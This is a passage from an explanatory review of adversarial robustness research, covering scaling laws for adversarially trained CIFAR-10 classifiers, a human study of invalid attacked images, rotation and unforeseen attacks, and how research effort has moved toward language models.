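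### What happens when the method changes

A scaling law describes one way of training, and a better method can quickly make its predictions obsolete. This had just happened to an earlier law from *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, loss function, number of attack steps and length of training, and used a million generated images in some runs. They then divided the range of computation into 19 bands and took the most robust network in each. Across these networks, robust accuracy under AutoAttack grew as FLOPs^0.01.

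With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, enough to raise it from 60 to 61.4 percent. One of their largest networks, a WRN-70-16, scored 59.92 percent. By their law, reaching 73.71 percent would take about a billion times as much computation as that network used, but four months later Bartoldson and colleagues reached it with about 34 times as much.

Rounding in the exponent can't explain the difference, since even an exponent of 0.015 would imply a factor of a million. The main change was the use of far more training images, produced by better generators. Debenedetti and colleagues had recommended work on extra data because networks trained with generated images gained more from added computation.

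Their work also shows how much unreported details can matter. They trained the WRN-70-16 to reproduce a published network with 63.58 percent robust accuracy, using the same design, data and loss. It fell 3.7 points short, and they could not find the reason despite checking the code and settings. The shortfall is larger than the 2.1-point gain that came with seven times the computation in the 2024 work.

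The newer law covers only WideResNets, and the larger vision transformer by Wu and colleagues has already beaten the record by 1.26 points. According to the law, a WideResNet would need about three times the record run's computation to match that gain. The transformer probably used about 1.4 times the record run's computation, assuming that computation per image grows in proportion to the number of weights.

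A new method could also make accuracy rise faster with scale, though no known method does. Suppose one matched the current method at the record run's budget with perfect images, but raised both exponents in the law from about 0.24 to 0.35. Halving the remaining distance to the ceiling would then take about 52 times the computation instead of 370, and reaching 88.7 percent would take about 10²⁷ FLOPs instead of 10³⁰.

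### Other images, and text

Gains from scale have been larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In the ImageNet experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues, 77 times the computation raised robust accuracy from 52.5 to 68.2 percent, about eight points for each tenfold increase. On CIFAR-10, the law predicts that ten times the computation of the record run would add only 2.4 points if image quality stayed the same.

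The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the ImageNet networks started from a lower accuracy and had a smaller perturbation budget, and the largest ones were trained on more than a billion web images. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to apply the CIFAR-10 law to adversarial training in general. Bartoldson and colleagues themselves wanted it tested with transformers on ImageNet. Debenedetti and colleagues had considered ImageNet impractical, since one large CIFAR-10 run already took more than 16 days on a machine with four graphics processors.

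*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, from 2025, tested a wider range of image models against attacks that don't use the model's weights, including random changes, masks over parts of the picture, added objects and changes of style. Ten times as much training data reduced the attacks' success rate by about 3.2 percent on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by about 13.4 percent. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more, which fits the importance of image quality on CIFAR-10. However, these attacks don't search for the worst permitted change, so their success rates can't be used to predict robust accuracy.

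Researchers have also asked whether extra computation helps when a trained model is answering. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that it helps mainly when the attacked inputs resemble the training data, so it is not a simple substitute for robust training.

Results for text are more encouraging. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) built spam classifiers from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, and trained them against an attack that uses gradients to choose misleading text. The computation needed to push the attack's success rate below 10 percent grew with model size N as N^0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. The computation used for the original training grew faster, so the defense's requirement fell from about 0.3 percent of that amount for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest.

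This is an easier goal than closing the gap on CIFAR-10, because the attack had a fixed strength and the defense only had to reach a fixed threshold. The strength of the attack used in training also mattered, since no model of any size reached the threshold when trained against a weaker attack that picks text at random.

Attackers can also use more computation. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that extra computation steadily improved attacks on language models, including adversarially trained ones, and that attackers gained more from it than defenders did. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, so larger models might still favor defenders in the long run.

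### Comparison with the largest AI training runs

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) puts most of the Claude language models that Anthropic released in 2026 below 10²⁶ FLOPs. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has since clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage that follows the initial training on text. The CIFAR-10 estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs is therefore at least 10,000 times the compute used for most of these models, although the largest may have used more than 10²⁶.

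The law also predicts that a budget of 10²⁶ FLOPs would bring accuracy to about 81 percent with the images used in 2024, seven points above the prediction for the record run. With perfect images, accuracy would reach nearly 87 percent. The record run used about one seventy-thousandth as much computing, but AI companies already use budgets of this size for other models, so a good part of the gap is within reach. It is less clear whether a classifier that sorts tiny pictures into ten categories would be worth the expense.

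### Could better algorithms make up the difference?

Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated how quickly this happens across AI in general, using mostly language models. The researchers combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They used three families of Llama models, each trained in the same way at several sizes, to estimate how much capability rises with computation alone. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms and data. By this estimate, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth each year.

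Bringing 10³⁰ FLOPs down to 10²¹, about the cost of the record run, means cutting the computation by a factor of 10⁹. If adversarial training improved sixfold a year, that would take

ln(10⁹) / ln(6) ≈ 11.6 years

Someone willing to use 10²⁶ FLOPs would need only a 10,000-fold improvement, which would take about five years. But the rate of improvement is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. The whole factor of 10⁹ would take a little over five years at fiftyfold a year, and 15 years at fourfold, the central estimate from the Llama 2 family.

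There is no evidence that even the central rate applies to robust image classifiers. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the rate may also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help little in small runs and much more in large ones. The CIFAR-10 record run was tiny compared with language model training runs, so improvements that work well in those runs may help less here.

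Adversarial training has had at least one comparable improvement. The WRN-28-10 of February 2023 was slightly more robust than the WRN-70-16 of late 2021 and used about a seventh of the computation per image. If the two training runs processed similar numbers of images, the computation needed to reach that robustness fell about sevenfold in little more than a year.

But that gain came mainly from a better image generator, and the estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs already assumes perfect images. Better generators can bring training closer to that assumption, but they can't lower the estimate. Only reductions in computation from other sources can, and these have been smaller. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the 2023 record with 20 percent less training computation. In 2025, the smaller transformer by Wu and colleagues slightly exceeded that record with a little over half the computation per image and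 the same number of epochs.

That is roughly a twofold saving in two years. At that pace, a factor of 10⁹ would take about 60 years. Two results are too few to establish a trend, and few researchers were submitting new models to the leaderboard during that time. More efficient training also would not raise the maximum robust accuracy. If the error floor in the law is real, about one attacked image in ten would still be misclassified no matter how much computing was used.

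## Is 100 percent the right target, given how people do on the same images?

A score of 100 percent under attack is the right target only if every altered image still shows its original class. Bartoldson and colleagues doubted this, partly because their scaling law leveled off near 90 percent, so they examined the altered images that their record model had misclassified. They judged that more than a quarter of these no longer showed the labeled class. If so, robust accuracy is closer to its practical limit than the leaderboard suggests. Other researchers think the benchmark is too easy, because a real attacker can do far more than make small changes to brightness values.

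### The human study

AutoAttack fooled the record model on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team labeled all the altered images at their own pace, choosing one of the ten classes for each and marking their confidence as low or high. They then labeled the original versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can read images, also labeled the altered ones.

On average, the three people were right on about 64 percent of the altered images, and GPT-4 was right on 44 percent. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, the team assumed that people would also be right on the 7,371 images that the model had labeled correctly under attack. This gives an average human accuracy of 90.46 percent on the 10,000 images.

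The team counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four judges labeled it correctly, or if one judge did so with high confidence. This left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. For 39 percent of the invalid images, most of the judges gave the same wrong label as the model. Some of these images had recognizable features of birds, deer or dogs that the originals lacked. The other invalid images mostly showed no clear object.

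| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 left without invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Adversarial training may also use images that no longer clearly match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that looks like either a horse or a dog after a ten-step PGD attack of the kind used in training. Training on it would still teach the network to call it a horse. They suggest removing such images from training as well as from the benchmark.

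### How far to trust the human score

Three judges from one research group are too few to represent people in general. The estimate also assumes that people would label all 7,371 unchecked images correctly. If they mislabeled 2 percent of them, the human score would fall by about 1.5 points.

The attack didn't cause all of the human errors. The judges' accuracy was about 25 percent lower on the altered images than on the originals, which means they mislabeled between 11 and 15 percent of the originals too. Without any attack, people would have scored only 96 or 97 percent by the same method. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.50 percent on unaltered test images, so an average person's score is not an upper limit for a network, which may recognize a tiny, blurred picture that a person can't.

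The comparison is also unequal because AutoAttack generated the images to fool the network, not people. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the human score measures how visible the correct class still is, and that people might do worse if someone could design images to fool them. Networks also do better on images made to fool a different network, as the 2017 model by Mądry and colleagues did.

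Removing the invalid images, on the other hand, favors the network. If AutoAttack made a horse look like a dog, a smaller change might have fooled the network while leaving the horse visible, which would still count as an error. The study didn't look for such changes. All 727 removed images also came from the network's errors, because nobody checked its correct answers for invalid images. Therefore, 79.49 percent is probably somewhat too high.

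### What a lower target does to the record

How much of the distance the leaderboard record covered in rising from 44.04 to 73.71 percent depends on the target:

| Target | Points still to gain | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (every image) | 26.29 | 53% |
| 92.73% (every image not judged invalid) | 19.02 | 61% |
| 90.46% (average person) | 16.75 | 64% |

Leaving out the invalid images gives a similar answer. The 2017 model's score on the remaining 9,273 images is unknown, but it can't be above 47.49 percent, because the model labeled only 4,404 images correctly under attack. The record model has therefore closed at least 65 percent of the gap between the 2017 model's score and the human score of 96.46 percent.

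A lower target makes the slowdown since 2020 look milder but doesn't remove it. The share of the remaining gap that researchers closed each year fell from about 17 to about 10 percent if the target is 90.46 percent, compared with 14 to 7 percent if the target is 100 percent.

People may also score higher on images made to attack a weaker network, because such an attack may succeed without visibly changing the object. Experiments with larger pictures support this.

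### Attacks that also fool people

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs to fool either an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one. They showed each picture to online participants for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Changes designed for the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. The largest changes tested for the adversarially trained network made people choose an animal other than the one in the original photograph about 90 percent of the time.

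The attack could also steer people toward a particular animal, which they then picked 60 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent by chance. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. The changes to the pictures had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as a robust network.

These changes were much larger than those in the standard benchmarks. The ℓ2 budget was 30, about five times the greatest distance that the usual ImageNet budget allows. Spread evenly across an image, that budget would shift every brightness value by about 20 steps out of 255, compared with a limit of 8 on CIFAR-10. The experiment supports the idea that attacks on robust networks change what people see, but with changes this large it can't confirm the count of 727 invalid images.

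Attacks on ordinary networks can influence people too, but the effect is weaker. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye to each of ten networks, then designed changes of up to 32 steps to fool all ten at once. They flashed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds. People made more mistakes than when the researchers added the same changes upside down, so the extra mistakes did not come from image noise alone. In another test, neither of the two answers was correct, and more than half the time people chose the one the attack was designed to produce. With unlimited time, people generally still recognized the original object.

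Even very small changes to an image can measurably affect people's judgments. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked a question such as which looked more like a cat. Across three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants chose the version that the attack favored about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. Some of the changes were as small as 2 steps. But choosing the more catlike of two pictures is different from mistaking a picture for a cat, so this bias is little evidence of how many benchmark images are invalid.

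Agreement between people and networks also depends on how researchers set up the test. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement fell to near chance when the experiments controlled for which images people saw and which answers they could choose. Some of the earlier agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as color. The judges in the CIFAR-10 study chose from all ten classes, so this kind of guessing was less likely to succeed than in a choice between two.

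### Robust networks still disagree with people

A robust network can share some of people's mistakes without recognizing objects as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. For each picture, they picked two classes, such as "lion" and "race car", and searched an image generator's inputs for a picture that one robust ImageNet network would classify as a lion and another as a race car. They made 1,008 pictures this way, using four networks, and had ten people choose between the two classes for each.

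People mostly agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other nine participants matched a person's choice 85 to 87 percent of the time, while the four networks' answers matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time. The networks' average had to be close to 50 percent because the two networks in each pair always gave opposite answers. An individual network could still have matched people much more often than the others, but none did.

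A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks from RobustBench that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often.

These pictures were not small alterations of photographs, so the disagreement doesn't show that adversarial training failed at its task. It does weaken one possible reading of the CIFAR-10 study, that the best networks already classify images roughly as people do and that most of their remaining errors come from bad test images. Even in that study, the judges found 1,902 of the 2,629 altered images valid.

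Adversarial training seems to make attacks more meaningful to people. In *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, Feng, Linsley and colleagues found that as ordinary networks became more accurate on ImageNet, larger changes were needed to fool them, but those changes fell less often on the parts of an image that people use to recognize the object. Adversarial training increased both the size of the changes needed and how often they fell on those parts. This fits the finding that attacks on robust networks are the most likely to mislead people. Fort's informal demonstration with two altered pictures and a lecture audience is also consistent with that finding.

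### Real attackers have more choices

The benchmark could also be too easy. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no convincing case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the video or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers make their images from scratch, so they have no original picture to stay close to.

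An ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it changes many brightness values by large amounts, so it usually exceeds the budget. Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

Carlini and colleagues' defense of the standard budget supports treating resistance to small changes as a reasonable minimum requirement for security. But a classifier that meets this requirement may still be insecure, and experiments with other kinds of change suggest that it often is.

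### Rotating and shifting the picture

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the attacker rotate a CIFAR-10 image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels in each direction. Such an attack involves only three numbers (the angle and two shifts), so the researchers could try a grid of 775 combinations on every image. They counted an image as broken if any combination fooled the network:

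| Training | Clean accuracy | One random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| Adversarial, against ℓ∞ changes | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% |
| On the worst of ten random rotations and shifts | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |

Adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, accuracy under the worst rotation and shift was 1.20 percent with this training, compared with 26.02 percent for an ordinary network. Training directly on rotated and shifted pictures worked far better on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose to about 82 percent when the network also labeled several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each image and returned the most common answer.

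Gradient-based attacks work well against ℓ∞-trained networks within their usual budget, but they are unreliable for finding the worst rotations and shifts. Following the gradient of the angle and shifts left the adversarially trained network with 33.24 percent accuracy, while the grid search reduced it to 6.02 percent. The loss rises and falls many times as the image rotates, so the gradient attack often gets stuck at a local peak.

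*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) gives a theoretical reason why robustness to small pixel changes can conflict with robustness to shifts. Its artificial task has one reliable feature and many weak ones, like that of Tsipras and colleagues, but arranges them in a grid like pixels. A classifier that relies on the reliable feature can resist small changes to every value, but it fails when a shift moves that feature to an unexpected place. Averaging the weak features avoids this problem because their positions don't matter, but small changes to all of them can reverse the classifier's answer. The paper proves that robustness to both attacks is nearly impossible on this task. Photographs have more varied features, so the conflict may be less severe for real networks.

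### Fog, snow and other unfamiliar changes

Robustness to ℓ∞ changes carries over to some other attacks, up to a point. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, then tested them on six attacks not used in training. These included artificial fog and snow, image stretching, and changes to JPEG compression, each optimized to fool the network. On their scale, 100 means doing as well as networks trained directly against the same attack.

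| Training budget (brightness steps) | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Average score against six unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training at the usual ImageNet budget of 4 steps tripled the score against unfamiliar attacks. Raising the budget to 32 steps improved the score on the standard ℓ∞ test by another 16 points but lowered the score against unfamiliar attacks by more than 10. Training against ℓ2 attacks worked somewhat better, with a best score of 50.7 against unfamiliar attacks.

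These experiments are several years old, and larger networks may generalize better. The billion-weight ImageNet model of Wang, Li and colleagues also did much better against ℓ2 attacks than earlier ℓ∞-trained networks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) found that the choice of starting network matters too. It compared 240 ways of adapting existing networks on six small datasets. All were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, then tested on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks and on ordinary damage such as blur. Convolutional networks that had first learned from large labeled datasets often did best. The paper still describes training against a fixed list of changes as inherently limited, because a deployed system may encounter others.

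### How much progress is that?

The invalid images are a good reason to estimate progress on the task the benchmark defines at more than 53 percent of the distance. The figure of 64 percent is reasonable, but it depends on three people's judgments and on a human score that a good network might exceed.

Even 53 percent is much too high an estimate of progress toward security. In the rotation experiment, ℓ∞ training raised accuracy from 2.80 to 6.02 percent, about 3 percent of the distance to 100. On the six unfamiliar attacks, the best ℓ∞-trained network closed about a third of the gap between an ordinary network's score and 100. Nobody can give one figure for security as a whole, because there is no complete list of what attackers might do.

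## How much effort has gone into the problem, and where did it go?

Robust accuracy could be rising slowly because the problem is hard or because few people have worked on it. Counting papers helps distinguish these explanations. The fullest count comes from a running list kept by Carlini, who helped break many of the failed defenses.

### Papers, money and computing

Carlini's list covers preprints about adversarial examples. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) describes the list as unfiltered, so a preprint's inclusion doesn't indicate its quality. The list also extends well beyond image classifiers, to malware detectors, speech systems, robots and chatbots.

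The literature grew quickly. *Wild Patterns* (2017) counted just over 150 preprints in the previous two years. In August 2019, Carlini's *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning* put the total at over 1,000 papers, with more than one new paper a day. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. That is about 2,000 papers a year since 2019, or nearly six a day.

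A research group at Waseda University now continues the list with a program trained on the old entries. The program adds any preprint it rates at least 40 percent likely to belong, so it probably includes some papers Carlini would have left out. It added 2,806 preprints between mid-September 2025 and the start of September 2026, about eight a day.

Most of this work came from machine learning researchers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 88 of the 1,549 papers at the four leading computer security conferences from 2019 to 2021 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defenses against them.

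The largest public program in these sources is Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started in 2019. In its program description, DARPA called the field "increasingly pessimistic" about building defenses, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019). Existing defenses worked only against attacks their designers had specified in advance, and DARPA (2019) wanted more general ones. Its example of an attack was an altered stop sign that a self-driving car reads as a 45 mph speed limit.

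Intel and Georgia Tech led one team in DARPA's GARD program, with a four-year, multimillion-dollar contract. Another team, led from the University of Maryland, received $3.1 million, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon requested $10 million for the whole program for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. Five years at that rate would be about $50 million, though 2024 may not have been a typical year. Part of the money paid for shared tools for evaluating defenses, including a public testbed, datasets and software that DARPA (2021) released.

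Some of the effort went into competitions. The Mądry group ran challenges, TRADES won the 2018 NeurIPS contest, and Google Brain sponsored a contest for classifiers that would never make a confident mistake, with no fixed limit on how the attacker could alter an image.

The record models have required modest amounts of computing. At the chip speed that Bartoldson and colleagues assumed, their record run would take a single chip about 900 hours. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the run would cost less than $3,000. This excludes generating the training images and the smaller runs used to choose the settings. Still, the salaries behind several thousand papers add up to far more, so most of the effort on this problem has been people's time.

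### How much of the work could have raised the record?

Most of the papers on Carlini's list were not attempts to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An attack paper can only lower a network's measured robust accuracy. A paper that explains why adversarial examples exist may help researchers build a more robust network later, but it doesn't produce one itself.

The best evidence on the number of defenses comes from the search behind AutoAdvExBench. Carlini and colleagues narrowed ten years of preprints to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. A language model then picked out 1,652 that might propose a defense, about one in six. The researchers kept doubtful cases to avoid missing many defenses, so the true number may be lower.

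Defenses were much more common at the leading conferences. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, reviewed more than 400 papers from six major conferences and journals over three years. About 74 percent of the papers in machine learning venues and 40 percent of those in computer vision venues were about defenses. These papers passed peer review, whereas many of the 10,000 preprints were never accepted anywhere and some are on other subjects.

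Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, made a more recent count covering all of AI security, including privacy. Among the papers cited in 16 review articles, 644 were on attacks and 518 on defenses. As in the earlier survey, papers from computer vision conferences were more often about attacks, and those from machine learning conferences were slightly more often about defenses. But the imbalance in vision was far larger this time. CVPR, the main vision conference, had 4.6 attack papers for every defense paper, and another vision conference had 17.

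Part of that difference comes from how the papers were selected. Some of the 16 reviews cover a single kind of attack, and the one on attacks without access to the model's weights cites 34 attack papers for every defense paper. The 2021 survey counted what the conferences had published, so it better shows how researchers divided their time. But in some applications, attack papers do outnumber defense papers. *SoK* (2022), a review of AI security in self-driving cars, covers 53 papers, of which 48 found new attacks and 8 developed effective new defenses.

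Zhang attributes the preference for attacks to their lower standard of proof. An attack is worth publishing if it succeeds just once, against one version of one model. A defense has to withstand attackers who adapt to it, on several models and datasets, without reducing accuracy much, and a later attack may still break it.

Only some of the defenses could have raised the record on RobustBench. It lists 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, equal to about 6 percent of the 1,652 possible defenses, and only around ten of those models set a record. Other defenses were ineligible or never entered. Adversarially trained networks set every record, so work on adversarial training was the most likely to raise it. Carlini and colleagues mention dozens of variants that differ only in training details, but do not count them. Even 200 such papers would be only 2 percent of the 10,000.

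Nobody knows what share of the defenses were unsound. The count of more than thirty broken defenses depends on which ones experts chose to attack. Researchers rarely get credit for breaking a single defense, so published attacks tend to cover eight or more at once. As a result, most of the 1,652 have probably never faced a serious attack by outside researchers. The surveys also don't give a share for certified methods or for explanations. Akhtar and colleagues report only that certified defenses and adversarial training stood out in the machine learning venues.

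Of the thousands of papers about adversarial examples, probably only hundreds were serious attempts to raise robust accuracy, and few of those used the large networks and large training sets that produced the later records.

### Carlini's two talks

In a 2019 talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini compared the field with image generation. Generated images had improved enormously in the three years from 2014, while six years of work on adversarial examples had produced much less progress. He also reviewed defenses from six conferences held between 2016 and 2018. Some or all of those he considered from each conference had already been broken.

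He blamed "cargo cult" evaluations, in which researchers follow the steps of a security test without seriously trying to break the defense. He also proposed measuring progress by how much researchers learn instead of how much robustness they gain. From earlier failures they had learned, for example, how defenses can hide gradients, which loss an attacker should use, and how adversarial examples transfer between networks. For 2019 he listed question marks in place of a new lesson.

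Three years later, in his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini was gloomier. He said the AES cipher, which encrypts data with a shared secret key, was "basically perfect" within six years, but that after more than six years of work on adversarial examples, researchers were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break.

Carlini thought the field had achieved something. Researchers who tried hard now knew how to test a defense properly. He was most surprised by certified robustness on ImageNet, but that came from a diffusion model, not from six years of training robust networks. He thought the field still had a chance of stopping practical attacks, and asked for more work on systems that people use.

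The leaderboard supports a more favorable view. The CIFAR-10 record rose by more than 13 points between the start of 2019 and 2022, and later attacks have not undone that gain. In his 2020 blog post, Carlini wrote that it would be better if defenses were obviously improving from year to year. Adversarial training was improving that way at the time, even though most of the new ideas around it were failing. His comparisons with image generation and cipher design also set a high standard. Few fields have moved as fast as image generation, and a cipher's designers can scramble a message in any way that works, while a classifier also has to agree with people about what is in a picture.

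Both judgments can be right, because Carlini was mostly describing the typical defense paper, whereas the record depends on a few of the best ones. He and his co-authors were no more optimistic in 2025, when *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues) still described robustness to small pixel changes as a "toy" problem that remained largely unsolved after a decade.

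### Did anyone outside research need the answer?

A company losing money to adversarial examples would have a strong reason to pay for better defenses. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems, for such losses and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or by an attacker computing gradients.

The researchers then examined data from a security company that uses a neural network to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the network could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them by hand. The great majority were unlike anything in the network's training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

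A 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector gave similar results. Entrants could not see inside the detector and had to fool it with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues concede they can't prove that no real attacker uses gradients. But no one has overturned the claim, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see these detectors' gradients, and simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are easier to make.

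Attackers also rarely face a neural network on its own. Facebook's spam detection combines machine learning with other methods in several layers. The first layers block bulk attacks, such as those that need many queries, so few events reach the neural networks at the end. The sender also doesn't get an immediate answer, which makes it harder to learn from failed attempts.

There are some reports of real attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews many of them and finds reasons to think the risk was often limited. Some of the attacks would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. Others were demonstrations by academics, sometimes on working products, and it was unclear who would want to do the same thing maliciously.

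For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about six kinds of attack, including adversarial examples. Each kind was possible against some of the systems they described, but researchers usually assumed that attackers had more access than real systems give them. Outsiders could generally either query a model and see its outputs or not reach it at all. For attacks that rely on queries, researchers often assumed an impractical number of queries.

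These findings help explain why companies put little money into the white-box test, though the test isn't a mistake, since its purpose is to measure the worst case. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, security practitioners have not prioritized defenses against adversarial examples because real attackers succeed with simpler methods.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems. None of these studies counts how many such systems use adversarial training. It is probably uncommon, judging by the low priority and the loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Researchers did less work on attacks that use physical objects. Akhtar and colleagues explain that printing or building an adversarial pattern is slow and awkward in a field that publishes quickly, so researchers often tested even these attacks only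 in simulation.

### The move to language models

Work on older kinds of model seems to have stopped growing around 2021. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), which reviews attacks on models that read tables of data such as financial records, found that the number of papers rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then leveled off. The review links this to growing interest in generative AI. Image classifiers have no comparable yearly count, but far fewer new models were added to RobustBench after 2022, and GARD was ending by 2024. Zhang's sample also contains fewer papers after 2022, but he warns that this is probably because review articles take years to catch up with new work.

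By 2025, Rando and colleagues were describing the shift to language models as one that had already happened. Language models had far more users than any CIFAR-10 classifier and offered researchers an easier route to publication. Zhang points out that every newly released model or interface gives attackers something new to break, and a first successful attack on it can be enough for a paper.

Measuring progress became harder as a result. A wrong label is easy to count, but deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgment, and researchers often leave that judgment to another language model that can itself be fooled. An attacker may type anything, so there is no limit like 8/255. Automated attacks also work less well on text, and when Rando and colleagues wrote, people still found the worst cases more reliably than programs did. Many companies change their models without notice,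 so a result from one month may be impossible to repeat the next. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade could pass without meaningful progress.

The titles on the Waseda list show roughly how far attention has moved. Of the roughly 145 papers from August 2026 that the program rated most likely to belong, about 60 concern language models or systems built on them, such as chatbots, AI agents and robots that follow written instructions. The true share is probably higher, because language-model papers are more common among the lower-rated entries. Only four of the 145 have "adversarial training" in their titles, and one of those is about linear models.

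## What do slow returns show about whether more effort would help?

After more than ten years of research, the best image classifiers still make far more mistakes under attack than on ordinary photographs. People use that history to argue that past effort achieved little, that the next unit of effort would achieve little, or that no effort could succeed. These three claims are easy to confuse, and the CIFAR-10 results support some much better than others.

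### Past returns, future returns and impossibility

How much past effort achieved depends on which work is counted, because most of it did not raise the record for robust accuracy and a few models raised it a lot. The record has risen by 29.67 points, or 2,967 test images. That is fewer than two images for each of the 1,652 preprints that may have proposed a defense, but about 300 for each of the ten or so models that set a record.

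The average return on past work is also a poor guide to the return on the next piece of work. Returns can start high and run out once the easy improvements are gone. They can also stay near zero until somebody finds the right version of an idea, as happened with adversarial training, which researchers tried and dismissed before 2017. The best evidence that returns are now low is the slowdown after October 2020, when the annual gain in robust accuracy, measured in points, fell by two thirds.

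Even after 2020, some kinds of work raised robust accuracy much more than others. A better image generator added more than four points to the record in 2023, while papers that tested small networks without extra images had almost no chance of raising it. Because the gains differed so much, no single number describes what more effort would achieve.

The CIFAR-10 results give the least support to the claim that no effort could succeed. Thousands of failed attempts are evidence only against the methods that people tried. Showing that success is impossible takes a proof, and the existing proofs cover only artificial tasks or single techniques, such as randomized smoothing under the ℓ∞ budget. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that an accurate and robust CIFAR-10 classifier does exist, though nobody knows how to train one.

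Someone deciding whether to fund more research mainly needs to know what the additional research would achieve. It can be worthwhile even if the final goal is out of reach. If the scaling law's ceiling of about 90 percent is real, the current method can never reach 100 percent robust accuracy, but it could still gain another 16 points.

### The case for pessimism

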